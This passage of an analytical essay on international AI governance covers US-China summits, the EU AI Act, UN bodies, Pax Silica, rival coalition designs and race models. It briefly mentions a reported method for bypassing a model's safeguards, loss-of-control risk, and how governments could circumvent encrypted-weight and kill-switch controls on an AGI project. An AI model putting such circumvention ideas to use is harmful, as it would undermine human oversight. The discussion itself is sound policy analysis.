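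Several analysts conclude that Washington gained little from the three summits. In Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*, Dan Wang of the consultancy Eurasia Group says Washington gained nothing strategically, while China won room on Taiwan and an easing of the technology embargo. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese scholar, thinks Xi wanted to keep the talks going without settling anything. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, says China now carries out its promises step by step. By holding some concessions back, it keeps something to bargain with if Washington becomes tougher.

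The administration disagrees. Trump said the United States had gone into the trip with "unmatched economic and diplomatic strength" and called it a great success. The Straits Times reported that Bessent counted the military agreement among the trip's main achievements. He treats the race and the safety talks as separate, so the United States can try to stay ahead while both countries agree that a machine should not start a major operation by itself.

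The critics have the better case on trade, since China has held back much of what Washington asked for. They are less convincing about what China gained. Earlier American presidents also said they did not support Taiwanese independence. The technology embargo has become looser in one way and tighter in another, and China turned away most of the H200s it could have bought. Another analyst quoted by Head Topics, Even Rogers Pay of the consultancy Trivium China, thinks merely keeping relations stable was significant after the American midterm elections and the scandal at Nvidia.

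Bargaining theory would not predict an American victory on AI. An accidental attack by an AI system could be disastrous for both countries, and under the Nash formula equal losses mean equal terms, such as a channel that both can use. American leverage in chips would matter more in a deal over something China wanted, but Washington did not offer to relax its chip controls. New limits on rented chips took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed them.

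Both countries made little use of their leverage, so the talks are a weak test of whether leverage shapes the rules. They do count against the idea that a lead in AI produces concessions by itself. A stronger test would be talks over a rule that would disadvantage one side much more than the other, such as a limit on training new models.

Cui Fan, an economist at a Beijing university, said in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) that the United States seems to want to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. This is close to Amodei's position in November. The same article rejects three-way nuclear negotiations for now as unfair, because China's arsenal is much smaller than that of Russia or the United States. Beijing could make a similar objection to any AI limit that froze the American lead.

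The next meeting should come at the G20 summit of major economies. WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026) reports that the summit will take place on 14 and 15 December at a resort owned by Trump's family, and lists China among the countries attending. Rubio expects AI to come up there. But Trump and Xi will also have to deal with their trade truce, which expires less than four weeks later, and analysts expect more ceremony than progress. By July, Washington had already cut back the summit's agenda and saw it mainly as a setting for the two leaders to meet, according to sources quoted in Patrick's *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (2026). That would leave little room for the other members to influence rules for AI.

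### Why refusing to negotiate is also a choice

In his speech at the APEC summit, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it. According to Interfax-Ukraine, he also said Americans had just invented superintelligence and should do nothing that could destroy its potential, though he acknowledged it had some bad elements that needed careful handling.

The speech and Trump's talk of joint guardrails can be consistent, although they seem to conflict. He objects to rules made by international bodies, where the United States is one of many members. In talks with Xi, there can be no agreement without American consent. Choosing who negotiates is a way of using power, as the votes at the world radio conferences showed.

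Even if the United States refused all negotiations, AI would still develop under certain conditions. Each government could do whatever its own laws allowed, and the countries with the most chips and the best models could do the most, like the stronger states in Krasner's broadcasting case.

What states do in the meantime can also become a rule. In 1957, the Soviet satellite Sputnik passed over other countries without their permission, and no government formally protested. Other satellites followed, and states came to accept that anyone could orbit above anyone else's territory. By the time the Outer Space Treaty confirmed the freedom to use space in 1967, it would have been very hard to take back. If several armed forces now let AI choose targets and nobody objects, a later ban would have to overcome an established practice and the weapons built around it. Amodei's idea of an "implicit" negotiation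 makes most sense in cases like this.

Refusing to negotiate could still be a reasonable choice for Washington. Early technical rules may be wrong, and a leader that expects its advantage to grow has less reason to hurry. Trump said "whoever wins SI wins", which suggests he expects a lasting American victory. If China catches up instead, as it has tended to, the United States will have given up the period when it could have asked for the most and left others to write the rules.

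### Who else is writing rules?

Four other efforts could shape the rules while Washington and Beijing talk. They differ greatly in what they require.

| Effort | Who takes part | What is binding | What could last |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 27 countries, and any company that offers a model in the EU | Testing, documentation and incident reports, with fines | Extra duties that depend on the computing power used in training |
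| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | 40 experts on the panel, and all 193 UN members in the dialogue | Nothing | An accepted scientific account of the risks |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | China and the countries that join it, such as Kazakhstan | No limits on AI in the original proposal | Shared technical standards |
| Pax Silica | The United States and partners such as Japan, South Korea, Britain and India | Nothing, since its declaration is political | Access to American technology in return for loyalty in supply chains |

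The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers have to document their models and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" also have to test them for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Roughly 10,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed could do that in a month.

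These rules reach American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe. In 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that developers can follow to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Europe doesn't lead in AI, but it could write rules for the companies that do because they wanted European customers.

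The most lasting part of the EU's approach may be its use of computing power as a threshold. Biden's October 2023 order had already required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California used the same number in a law on frontier models later that year, a small example of path dependence. A computing threshold can miss capable smaller models, so it helps that the Commission can change the EU's number without a new law and designate models that fall below it.

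The UN General Assembly created its scientific panel and the Global Dialogue in August 2025. The panel's 40 members serve as individuals and publish an annual report that assesses the evidence without prescribing policy. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Governments use the dialogue to exchange views. Its first two meetings are planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027.

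Neither body can compel anyone to act. The closest precedent is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which published its first assessment in 1990, two years before governments adopted the UN's climate convention. Its reports gave negotiators a common set of facts but did not make the largest emitters accept deep cuts. The AI panel's mandate also covers only non-military AI, which is narrower than Amodei's argument would require.

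China has supported a central role for the UN since the Geneva talks, but it has also built its own organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2025, and Beijing launched it a year later. The proposal asked countries to share technology and align their rules and technical standards. It is aimed largely at developing countries, which Beijing is also courting with free, downloadable models, as Roytburg notes.

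This could matter more than the absence of binding limits suggests. If a country's hospitals and tax offices build their systems on Chinese models, its officials will learn to use Chinese tools and tests, and switching will become expensive. Arthur described this process, which doesn't require a treaty. Downloadable models weaken this dependence, though, because users can keep them and still adopt American ones.

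The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals to data centres. Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea were among the first countries to sign its declaration, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined in early 2026. The declaration creates no legal duties. Countries join because they hope to gain things such as chips and investment, and because they fear what they might lose by staying out. It is the closest existing thing to the chip-sharing coalition Amodei wants, except that several members are not democracies. The United States has evidently chosen partners more for their money, minerals and factories than for their political systems.

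If Pax Silica lasts, it could establish that a country gets advanced AI by siding with the United States on supply chains, whatever its record on civil liberties. The United States is also building smaller groups. Trump said that a November meeting of the Quad, which also includes India, Australia and Japan, had produced a "Quad SI accelerator", according to a transcript published by a partisan newsletter (tierneyrealnewsnetwork, 2026, *Transcript of Trump Press Conference After Asia Summit Trip, November 20, 2026*). At the same press conference, he announced penalties for American companies that build data centres abroad. Those penalties would give Gulf states that joined Pax Silica partly to attract such data centres less reason to follow American rules and more reason to consider Chinese offers.

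## Should one state or a coalition of democracies set the terms?

A coalition of democracies would have more leverage over AI than the United States alone, because no single country controls everything needed to make advanced chips. But it would make decisions more slowly, and its members would argue about who should belong. Whether it could restrain its strongest member would depend on its voting rules and on who physically controls the machines, and Amodei has proposed little on either.

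### The case for the United States alone

The simplest argument for a single leader is speed. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a proposal for a national programme to build superintelligence, treats the race with China as already under way. It cites Chinese infrastructure plans worth about a quarter of a trillion dollars, adjusted for local prices, and describes Chinese labs as serious contenders even without spying. If that is right, the United States doesn't have months to consult allies.

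Secrets are also easier to keep in a small group. Suppose each government with access to a secret has an independent 5% chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance that it stays secret for the year is 95% with one government and about 63% (0.95⁹) with nine. The real difference is probably smaller, since spies would try the American laboratories first whether or not allies took part.

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the American government would take charge of building superintelligence, that the leading labs would merge more or less voluntarily, and that Congress would spend trillions on chips and power. He thought private labs could not protect their work from Chinese spies, and he wanted a "sane chain of command" in place of "random CEOs".

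*America's Superintelligence Project* proposes something like the nuclear chain of command, so that no one person or group could use the technology unchecked. The comparison is not very reassuring, because a chain of command establishes who is in charge without limiting what that person can do. In the American nuclear system, officers confirm that an order comes from the president, but nobody else has to approve it.

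Aschenbrenner also expected a coalition of democracies to form, with Washington in charge. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a review of his forecasts, found that as of 21 May 2026 most of the technical forecasts it examined were holding up and most of the political ones were not. The labs had not merged, Congress had not spent the trillions he expected, no coordinated coalition existed, and export controls had loosened. Some of his deadlines run to 2027 or 2028, so he could still turn out to be right.

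The Trump administration relies on companies instead of a national project. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) states that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". Its first chapter, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), leaves innovation to the private sector and supports American open models because they could become global standards in parts of business and research. The plan also aims to export American hardware, models and standards to every country "willing to join America's AI alliance", as quoted by MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

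American Global Strategies, a consultancy founded by former Trump officials, takes the commercial reasoning further. Its paper *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China* argues that controls on general-purpose AI technology may no longer be useful, and that whoever ends up with the largest ecosystem will have a significant presence in the Chinese market. Amodei objects to treating AI mainly as a product to spread around the world, because he thinks it will decide military power. People who agree that America should lead can therefore take opposite positions on selling chips to China.

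The claim about standards is partly right. Arthur's work on competing technologies explains why a widely used system attracts still more users. But the European Union has written binding rules for companies based elsewhere, and the country with the most chips may not have the most users. The British think tank Chatham House points out in *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) that researchers and businesses in many countries already build on Chinese open models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. These models appeal to governments that worry about depending on an American supplier. Product standards also differ from limits on weapons. A Brazilian hospital's use of American software gives Washington no say over what the Chinese army builds.

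### Amodei's coalition

The coalition Amodei described in June 2026 starts with the chip supply chain. Members would freely share chips and the machines that make them, and work together to deny both to adversaries. He credits American export controls with much of the current lead over China and wants allies to adopt similar ones.

Members would also coordinate their rules for dangerous models. At home, Amodei wants independent testers to check every model above a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. If members adopted compatible rules, companies would face less paperwork and regulators could learn from each other. Members' police and intelligence agencies would cooperate against misuse, such as a terrorist group trying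 to make a biological weapon.

Some of the attractions of membership are economic. Members could align their rules for approving medicines, for example, so that drugs developed with AI reached patients sooner. They would also coordinate support for workers, because a wave of job losses in one country can spread to others.

Under the mutual defence part, which goes well beyond an export agreement, members would jointly produce cyberdefences and drones, share intelligence that AI collects, and maintain computing power for classified work. Amodei thinks a country three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. If he is right, a member without its own frontier AI would depend on its allies to survive.

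In return, every member would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards similar to those he proposes for the United States. These include a ban on using fully autonomous weapons at home, and possibly an off switch for such weapons, controlled by judges or a legal panel. Governments could no longer get around privacy law by buying bulk personal data from brokers. Anyone facing government action would have a right to AI at least as capable as what the government was using against them.

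The United States would not currently qualify because, by Amodei's account, American law lets the government buy personal data and analyse it in bulk. If the standards applied from the start, the United States, as the coalition's most important founder, would have to change its laws first. If they applied only to countries that joined later, those countries could reasonably complain of a double standard.

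Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs. Amodei proposes no voting rule and does not say who would judge whether a country met the standards or who could expel one that stopped meeting them. Without a procedure, those decisions would probably fall to the country whose products the others most needed.

### Three other designs

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposed a looser arrangement in which members would commit to regulating their own frontier AI, sharing its benefits, and keeping high-risk systems from non-members. Most states willing to make these commitments could join, though O'Keefe left open whether membership should be limited to democracies. An international body would publish safety standards, which members would write into their own laws. Its experts would carry out inspections, and members would review each other, as countries do in the Financial Action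 Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. A state that broke the rules could lose its membership and with it access to frontier chips and software.

O'Keefe wants the countries that would receive benefits to help shape the package from the start. He also thinks procedures are needed to stop powerful members from acting alone, but he does not specify them. He acknowledges that his plan works best if private companies build most frontier AI, because governments may be less willing to regulate their own projects. The joint defence work in Amodei's coalition would create government projects of this kind.

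*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) separates defence from other work on AI. A small core, beginning with the American and British AI safety institutes, would study the most dangerous capabilities and develop countermeasures. Canada, Australia and New Zealand would not join automatically, even though they share intelligence with those two countries. A wider group would bring together the countries that supply computing hardware, and China could join if it set up its own safety institute. Beyond that group, scientists from many countries would share their findings. Governments would still regulate companies.

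This design spares countries from having to agree on one membership list for every purpose. A government could discuss common safety problems with China without showing it classified work. Amodei thanks two of the four authors, Cuéllar and Jason Matheny, for comments on drafts of his June essay, so the similarities between the two texts are not independent support for a coalition.

MacAskill's plan is the most detailed. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), he proposes that governments build AGI together in an organization modelled on Intelsat. He admits that many of the specifics are probably wrong. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four matter to the chip supply chain. He leaves Taiwan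 out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later.

Members would need the project's approval to train a model outside it using more than 10²⁷ operations. Countries that stayed out but obeyed the same limit would receive a share of the profits, restricted access to the models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke the limit would lose all AI-related trade. The treaty would be temporary, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

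| Design | Who can join | How members decide | What outsiders face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition of democracies | Like-minded democracies first, then states that meet the standards | No voting rule, and each state keeps full authority | Adversaries get no chips or chipmaking machines |
| Chips for Peace | Most states that accept the three commitments | Negotiated standards, with inspections and peer review | High-risk AI only on the members' terms |
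| Coalition defence | Britain and the United States in the core, many more in the wider groups | Governments regulate their own companies | Scientific exchange, but no access to the most sensitive work |
| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founders, then others that invest, including China | Weighted votes, with 52% for the United States | Benefits if they obey the training limit, no AI trade if they do not |

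### Who could cut off a rival?

A simplified example shows how much leverage a coalition adds. Suppose America designs chips, the Netherlands makes the machines that print them, and South Korea makes the memory. All three are essential, and a rival would gain 120 from having the chips.

Any one of the three countries can cut off the rival by refusing to sell. But none can supply it alone, so America cannot offer chips in return for a concession unless the other two agree. If the rival and the three suppliers are all indispensable, and each would get nothing without a deal, the Nash bargaining solution divides the gain of 120 equally. Each gets 30, so America has only a quarter of the gain to bargain over.

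Sharing chips within the coalition makes membership more attractive, but once all three members have finished chips, any of them can sell some to the rival or rent it computing power. The other two can't undo that by refusing to supply the rival themselves, so the cut-off then lasts only if all three maintain it.

Now suppose the rival learns to make equally good memory at no extra cost. South Korea's share falls to zero, and the remaining three parties split the 120 equally, so America and the Netherlands each get 40 instead of 30. If making its own memory costs the rival 20 more, South Korea can still ask for up to 20. America or the Netherlands can still cut off the rival until it finds replacements for their products too.

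If Epoch AI's forecasts are right, China will replace South Korean memory chips sooner than Dutch chipmaking machines, so South Korea should want to trade its leverage for a say in the rules sooner than the Netherlands does. The United States also has reason to hurry. Huawei already designs its own AI chips, so withholding American designs does less damage than it would if China had no designs of its own.

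The allies could also use their leverage against the United States, since American companies need the same inputs. Forethought lists threats the suppliers could make to get a share of control over AGI, including refusing to supply the United States or selling to China instead. Carrying out these threats would be damaging, but MacAskill thinks governments may take much greater risks if they believe AGI is near and could leave them powerless.

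### The June 2026 suspension

When a US government order led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, America's allies saw how easily Washington could cut them off. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June and covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees.

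A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The reasons for the letter are less certain. Anthropic believed officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The company said they had given it only verbal evidence, and that the method exposed minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger.

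The order made no exception for allies. It covered British officials, even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. Two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter allowing Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). On 30 June, Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls (Engadget, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, 2026).

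MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its cybersecurity safeguards and cooperate more with the American government. Lutnick wrote that the two sides had worked to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI also received a request to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

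The suspension is good evidence that a single state can act quickly. One department cut off worldwide access to two models in an evening, and a coalition that had to vote first could hardly have acted as fast. That speed would have been valuable if the flaw had been serious. But foreign customers depended on a decision by a government they had no part in choosing, and the terms for restoring access were left to that government and an American company. A coalition could keep most of the speed by letting any member order a suspension for a few days and requiring a vote to extend it.

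The order also weakens the argument that a purely national project would be more secure and no less capable. Zelikow and colleagues point out that the best AI researchers come from many countries, and enough of them have to believe their work makes more than one country safer. A rule that bars a company's foreign employees from its newest models protects secrets, but the company also loses their help with those models.

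Britain had a similar experience with the atomic bomb. British scientists worked on the American project during the war, but in 1946 Congress passed a law that ended most of the sharing. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952, and close cooperation resumed only in 1958. Few of today's allies could respond to a cut-off by quickly building a frontier model. MacAskill mentions a possible "Airbus for AGI", a joint project like the one that let European countries compete with American aircraft makers, but thinks it would take a long time.

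### Could allies restrain the United States?

A main argument for a coalition is that it would prevent its strongest member from abusing AI. MacAskill reasons that few leaders of democracies want to become dictators, so the typical leader in a group is safer than one picked at random. Each country would also demand safeguards, because each would fear losing its independence. This is persuasive if the typical member's vote decides what happens, but under MacAskill's own plan it often would not.

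The United States would have 52% of the votes and could win any ordinary decision alone. Major decisions would include choosing the company that builds the AI, setting limits on the values it learns, and deciding when to release it. These would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would need another 14.7 percentage points and at least five of the other eight founders. Any four of the others could therefore block a release it wanted.

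The other members could never force a major decision, because together they have only 48% of the vote. They also could not punish the United States for breaking the rules, since enforcement is a major decision too. MacAskill accepts this inequality because he thinks the United States would otherwise refuse to join.

The two-thirds vote may also restrain the United States less than it seems to. Outside investors can buy 23% of the shares, but companies get no votes. If companies bought all of them and only voting shares counted, the United States would have

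52 / 77 ≈ 67.5%

which is more than two-thirds by itself. The rule about founders would then be the only real limit.

A government willing to seize the project might ignore votes, so MacAskill adds physical limits. Half the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. The project would encrypt each model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and give every founding country a part. Two-thirds of these countries would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights.

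These measures would make a takeover harder, but a data centre needs the weights in usable form while the model runs. American officials might copy the weights at that point, or disable the switches on American soil. Allies could also stop supplying chips, but the United States could go on using the chips it already had for several years. The physical limits would probably work best as a warning that gives allies some time to respond.

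Amodei's coalition has no comparable limits. An ally that objected to American conduct could leave or withhold its own products. Ikenberry's work on postwar settlements suggests that the lack of limits would make joining less attractive, because weaker states accept a leader's order more readily if the leader limits its own power.

A coalition should at least look more legitimate than one country giving orders, but the difference can be small. The nine founding members in MacAskill's proposal have about 9% of the world's population, compared with about 4% for the United States alone, and do not include India, the largest democracy. He concedes that the group is unrepresentative and unjust to most people, but thinks it may be the most that is feasible.

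The original Intelsat suggests that even a country far ahead can want partners for the sake of its reputation. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* recounts that the American government wanted a global satellite system partly to win goodwill abroad in its contest with the Soviet Union. O'Keefe's plan would be more legitimate than MacAskill's because it would let poorer countries help write the terms. Under either plan, a closed coalition still could not govern risks that arise outside it.

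### Who belongs?

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued an "AI diffusion rule" that sorted countries by how far it trusted them with advanced chips. The rule put a small set of close allies in a group with almost no restrictions and countries under an arms embargo in another (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Most others fell in between and faced limits. Nury Turkel of the Hudson Institute names Latvia, Estonia and Lithuania, all democracies and NATO members, among the countries that voiced concerns. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May, before companies had to comply.

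The quarrel was only about chips, and the United States had drawn up the list by itself. A coalition that also shared military AI would face harder disputes, and every existing member might want a say. India would be a difficult case because the V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research centre, classifies it as an electoral autocracy, while the Economist Intelligence Unit calls it a flawed democracy. Excluding India would deprive the coalition of a huge market and many engineers, but admitting it would make the democratic standard look negotiable.

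The United States has been flexible about the membership of Pax Silica, which suggests it would be flexible again. The think tank CNAS (2025) advised the US government to keep building data centres with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, as long as safeguards prevented either country from overtaking the United States in computing power.

Judging what governments do with AI would be easier than deciding which of them are democracies. Inspectors can check whether a police force uses autonomous weapons or buys bulk data, although secret surveillance would be hard to find. Amodei's proposed ban on AI-powered repression partly takes this approach. A coalition that chose members by their conduct would admit a monarchy that accepted the safeguards. That may be reasonable for an agreement on AI, but it would make "coalition of democracies" a misleading name.

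Members can also change after they join. If an elected government started using AI to suppress its opponents, it would already have the chips and perhaps models that the coalition had shared. O'Keefe warns that a state might take its benefits and then leave, so he wants forms of sharing that can survive a member's defection. Giving members access to a model over the internet is safer than handing over its weights, because the supplier can end that access. But Washington used that power in June, so a cautious ally would want its own copy of the weights.

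The most serious case would be democratic backsliding in the United States. Under MacAskill's rules, the other members could not expel it. In Amodei's coalition, they would have to decide whether they could manage without American chips, models and military protection. A coalition could protect its members from abuse by a small member such as Estonia much more easily than from abuse by the country with most of the computing power.

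### Keeping members in line

Every member benefits from an embargo, but the country that gives up the most sales pays for it. Suppose each of three members gains 30 from a complete embargo. A sale to the rival earns the seller 20 and reduces every member's gain by 10. A country that sells while the other two hold back gets

30 − 10 + 20 = 40

so it does better by cheating. If all three sell, each ends up with 30 − 30 + 20 = 20, less than the 30 they would have had by holding back.

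The other two members can solve this by paying the seller not to cheat. Cheating gains the seller 10 and costs the others 20 between them, so any payment between 10 and 20 would leave both sides better off than if the seller cheated. MacAskill suggests a similar arrangement, in which the project would order enough chips to make up for what suppliers lose by giving up other customers.

The Western allies had trouble enforcing shared export controls during the Cold War. Their Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which O'Keefe mentions as a possible early model for Chips for Peace, restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc. In the early 1980s, a Toshiba subsidiary sold the Soviet Union machine tools fitted with control systems from a Norwegian state-owned company. American officials believed the tools helped make Soviet submarines quieter. Japan and Norway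 both benefited from Western naval strength, but their companies still weakened it for profit.

Members could also free-ride on safety and defence by leaving the expensive testing and cyberdefences to the United States, which would then have a fair reason to demand more votes. The coalition would become a weaker check on American power.

### Does Washington want partners?

American policy in 2026 offers allies access to technology much more readily than a share of control. Chatham House summed up the Action Plan as seeking "customers, not partners", and an Atlantic Council commentator judged its approach to partnerships "all sticks, few carrots". A later Atlantic Council article describes a small move in the other direction. At a 2026 summit in India, White House adviser Michael Kratsios announced an initiative to include partner countries' leading AI companies in American export packages.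 The initiative would give those companies some business but would not give their governments a vote on how the United States uses AI.

MacAskill expects the United States to accept partners if they offer something it cannot easily get alone. They could promise it the first advanced chips, let their scientists join the project, and share the cost. He projects that the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. He thinks American leaders will find sharing control more attractive if they expect an intelligence explosion, though he thinks they probably won't.

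He therefore suggests that other democracies form a group first and then negotiate with the United States together. In the three-supplier example, South Korea loses its influence once the rival can make memory. If South Korea had already agreed with the Netherlands that neither would sign a deal without the other, Washington would still need South Korea's consent. The two countries would have to agree early, because the Netherlands would have less reason to sign once South Korea had lost its leverage.

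## Should rivals have a say from the start?

The case for including rivals from the start is strongest for limits on AI that could escape human control, because such limits need inspections inside rival states. It is weaker for rules against AI-powered repression, which an authoritarian government has little reason to accept. Critics of a democratic lead also face a difficulty, because their most detailed alternative would require inspections more intrusive than any the United States and China have accepted from each other.

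### Does a bigger lead make AI safer?

*The Hopium Wars*, by the physicist Max Tegmark (2024), argued that Amodei's "entente" would damage American security, whatever one thinks of China. If nobody knows how to control AI that is smarter than people, he argued, the country that builds it first gains nothing, and in a race to AGI "the only winners will be machines". He wanted the American and Chinese governments to set safety standards, as they do for aircraft and medicines, and to allow only AI that its developers could show to be controllable. Each government would have a reason to do this even if the other did not, because uncontrollable AI also endangers the country that builds it.

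The argument depends on loss of control being likely. If it is unlikely, the winner may get the advantage Amodei describes. In a later post, Tegmark described a split among people who work on AI safety, with one camp treating superintelligence as inevitable and wanting its own side to build it first.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues against the related belief that a country should drop its safety rules to win the AI race. He thinks this makes sense only if the lead will last, if rules slow companies down a lot, and if getting ahead makes a country safer. He doubts all three, and on the first he cites the performance gap between American and Chinese models, which shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. He argues that when one country deregulates, the other has more reason to follow, and both end up with more dangerous AI and little advantage.

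The figures come from an index published in 2025. A 2% gap in test scores could take months to close, and in 2026 ChinaTalk still put China six to seven months behind the United States.

Much of Abiri's criticism also does not apply to Amodei, who wants the government to be able to block dangerous models. When Congress considered banning state regulation of AI for ten years, with no federal rules to replace it, Amodei opposed this and told Patel it was "a crazy thing to do". The criticism applies better to politicians who adopt the goal of beating China and leave out the safety rules.

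Anthropic answers the race objection by arguing that a close race is more dangerous than a wide lead. If Chinese labs are level or just behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

A 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman helps to show when this is true. In a simple version, two teams race to build AI, and each can go faster by taking less care. Let s be the chance that the winner's AI is safe. Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability, on a scale where abandoning all caution is worth 1. Finally, let e be the enmity between the teams. It is 0 if a team would be just as happy for the other to succeed, and 1 if it would find the other's success as bad as a disaster. If both teams know Δ, the leader can afford to be careful up to

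s = Δ / e

with a maximum of 1. If it took any more care, the second team would do better by cutting corners and overtaking it.

With a lead (Δ) of 0.3 and enmity (e) of 0.5, the winner's AI has a 60% chance of being safe. Doubling the lead would raise that to 100%, but if the measures that doubled the lead also doubled the enmity, the chance would stay at 60%. Anthropic is therefore right that a wide lead can allow the leader to be cautious, but how the leader gets that lead matters. Chip controls, for example, may widen the gap and also convince Beijing that an American victory would be a disaster.

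The model also has only two teams, but American companies compete with each other as well. Anthropic would still worry about OpenAI even if the United States had a long lead over China. This is one reason the coordination between companies that Amodei proposed in September matters even if that lead grows.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding is sceptical of the whole strategy. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he writes that he isn't convinced a large American lead would be safer, and quotes a finding from the same 2016 research. That finding is about adding teams to a race, so it provides little evidence on whether a wider lead helps.

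His objection about timing is better. In January 2025 Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and in May 2026 Anthropic expected it by 2028. Ding found that earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to spread through economies and armies. Electricity changed armies gradually, mainly through communication, transport and logistics. If AI takes ten years to affect national power, China will have ten years to build its own chip industry, and the lead that controls created may be gone by the time it is needed.

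This history is a better guide to whole armies than to cyberattack, where a government could use a new model within days. METR's evidence that AI research has sped up also makes a slow transition less likely. But ChinAI points out a drawback of chip controls that applies even if AI advances quickly. Governments may one day want to verify limits on AI with devices built into chips, and that will be harder if the controls have damaged cooperation with China.

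### Dangers that cross borders

Verification is also the main concern of Jordan Ryan, a former senior UN official. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) points out that an engineered disease would threaten people whether or not their governments belonged to Amodei's coalition. To control such dangers, inspectors have to see where the risks are, and the people who must follow the rules need some say in writing them. A coalition of friendly governments can inspect its own laboratories but not the ones it fears most, which are outside the coalition.

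Ryan also notes that developing countries appear in Amodei's June essay only as recipients of benefits. Many have weak cyberdefences and hospitals with little spare capacity, so they are among the most exposed to the dangers Amodei describes. Ryan wants the UN General Assembly to start work on verification before the next major leap in AI, with the most exposed countries at the centre of setting standards for testing and reporting. A body broader than any one coalition would certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

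Ryan raises a serious objection to his own argument. Governments spent years negotiating inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. He concludes that if verification is hard, governments should start designing it early.

The Soviet Union helped to found that treaty and then ran a huge secret weapons programme in breach of it, so including a rival in a treaty is of little use if nobody can check what it does. But the United States ended the talks on inspections. American officials argued that inspections would miss cheats and expose commercial and defence secrets, and AI companies could make the same complaint. A coalition led by the United States would not necessarily be more willing to accept inspections than a wider group.

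Supporters of a coalition can reply that it could start small and grow. Members could try out inspections on each other before asking anyone else to accept them, and under Amodei's proposal more countries could join as they met the standards. This would probably get some rules into force sooner than a UN process. But countries that joined later would have to accept terms that others had written, and a rival that stayed out would keep its laboratories closed to inspectors.

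Ryan makes a stronger case for broad participation in inspection than in drafting. He praises the nuclear treaties for including rivals, but the two superpowers largely drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That precedent better supports giving the main rival a say from the start than giving every country one.

### Would Beijing be signing its own removal?

Giving a rival a say is hard if one also hopes its government will disappear. Patel pressed Amodei on this, saying that if people cannot accept autocracy once powerful AI exists, the leading country would seem entitled to decide which kinds of government are allowed.

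Amodei denied endorsing the interventionist view and warned against committing to overthrow every authoritarian government. But he said interventionism "may end up being the right view" or may be too extreme. He did endorse the weaker claim that authoritarian rule may become a much graver problem once governments have AGI.

He also hoped that dictatorship would become obsolete, as feudalism did after industrialization. One idea was to give everyone in an authoritarian country an AI model that defended them from surveillance. If this went far enough, he said, such countries might "disintegrate from the inside". Patel replied that technology could just as easily make democracy obsolete. He also thought that engaging with China in the 1970s and 1980s had been right, because it helped make more than a billion people much better off, even though the government stayed authoritarian.

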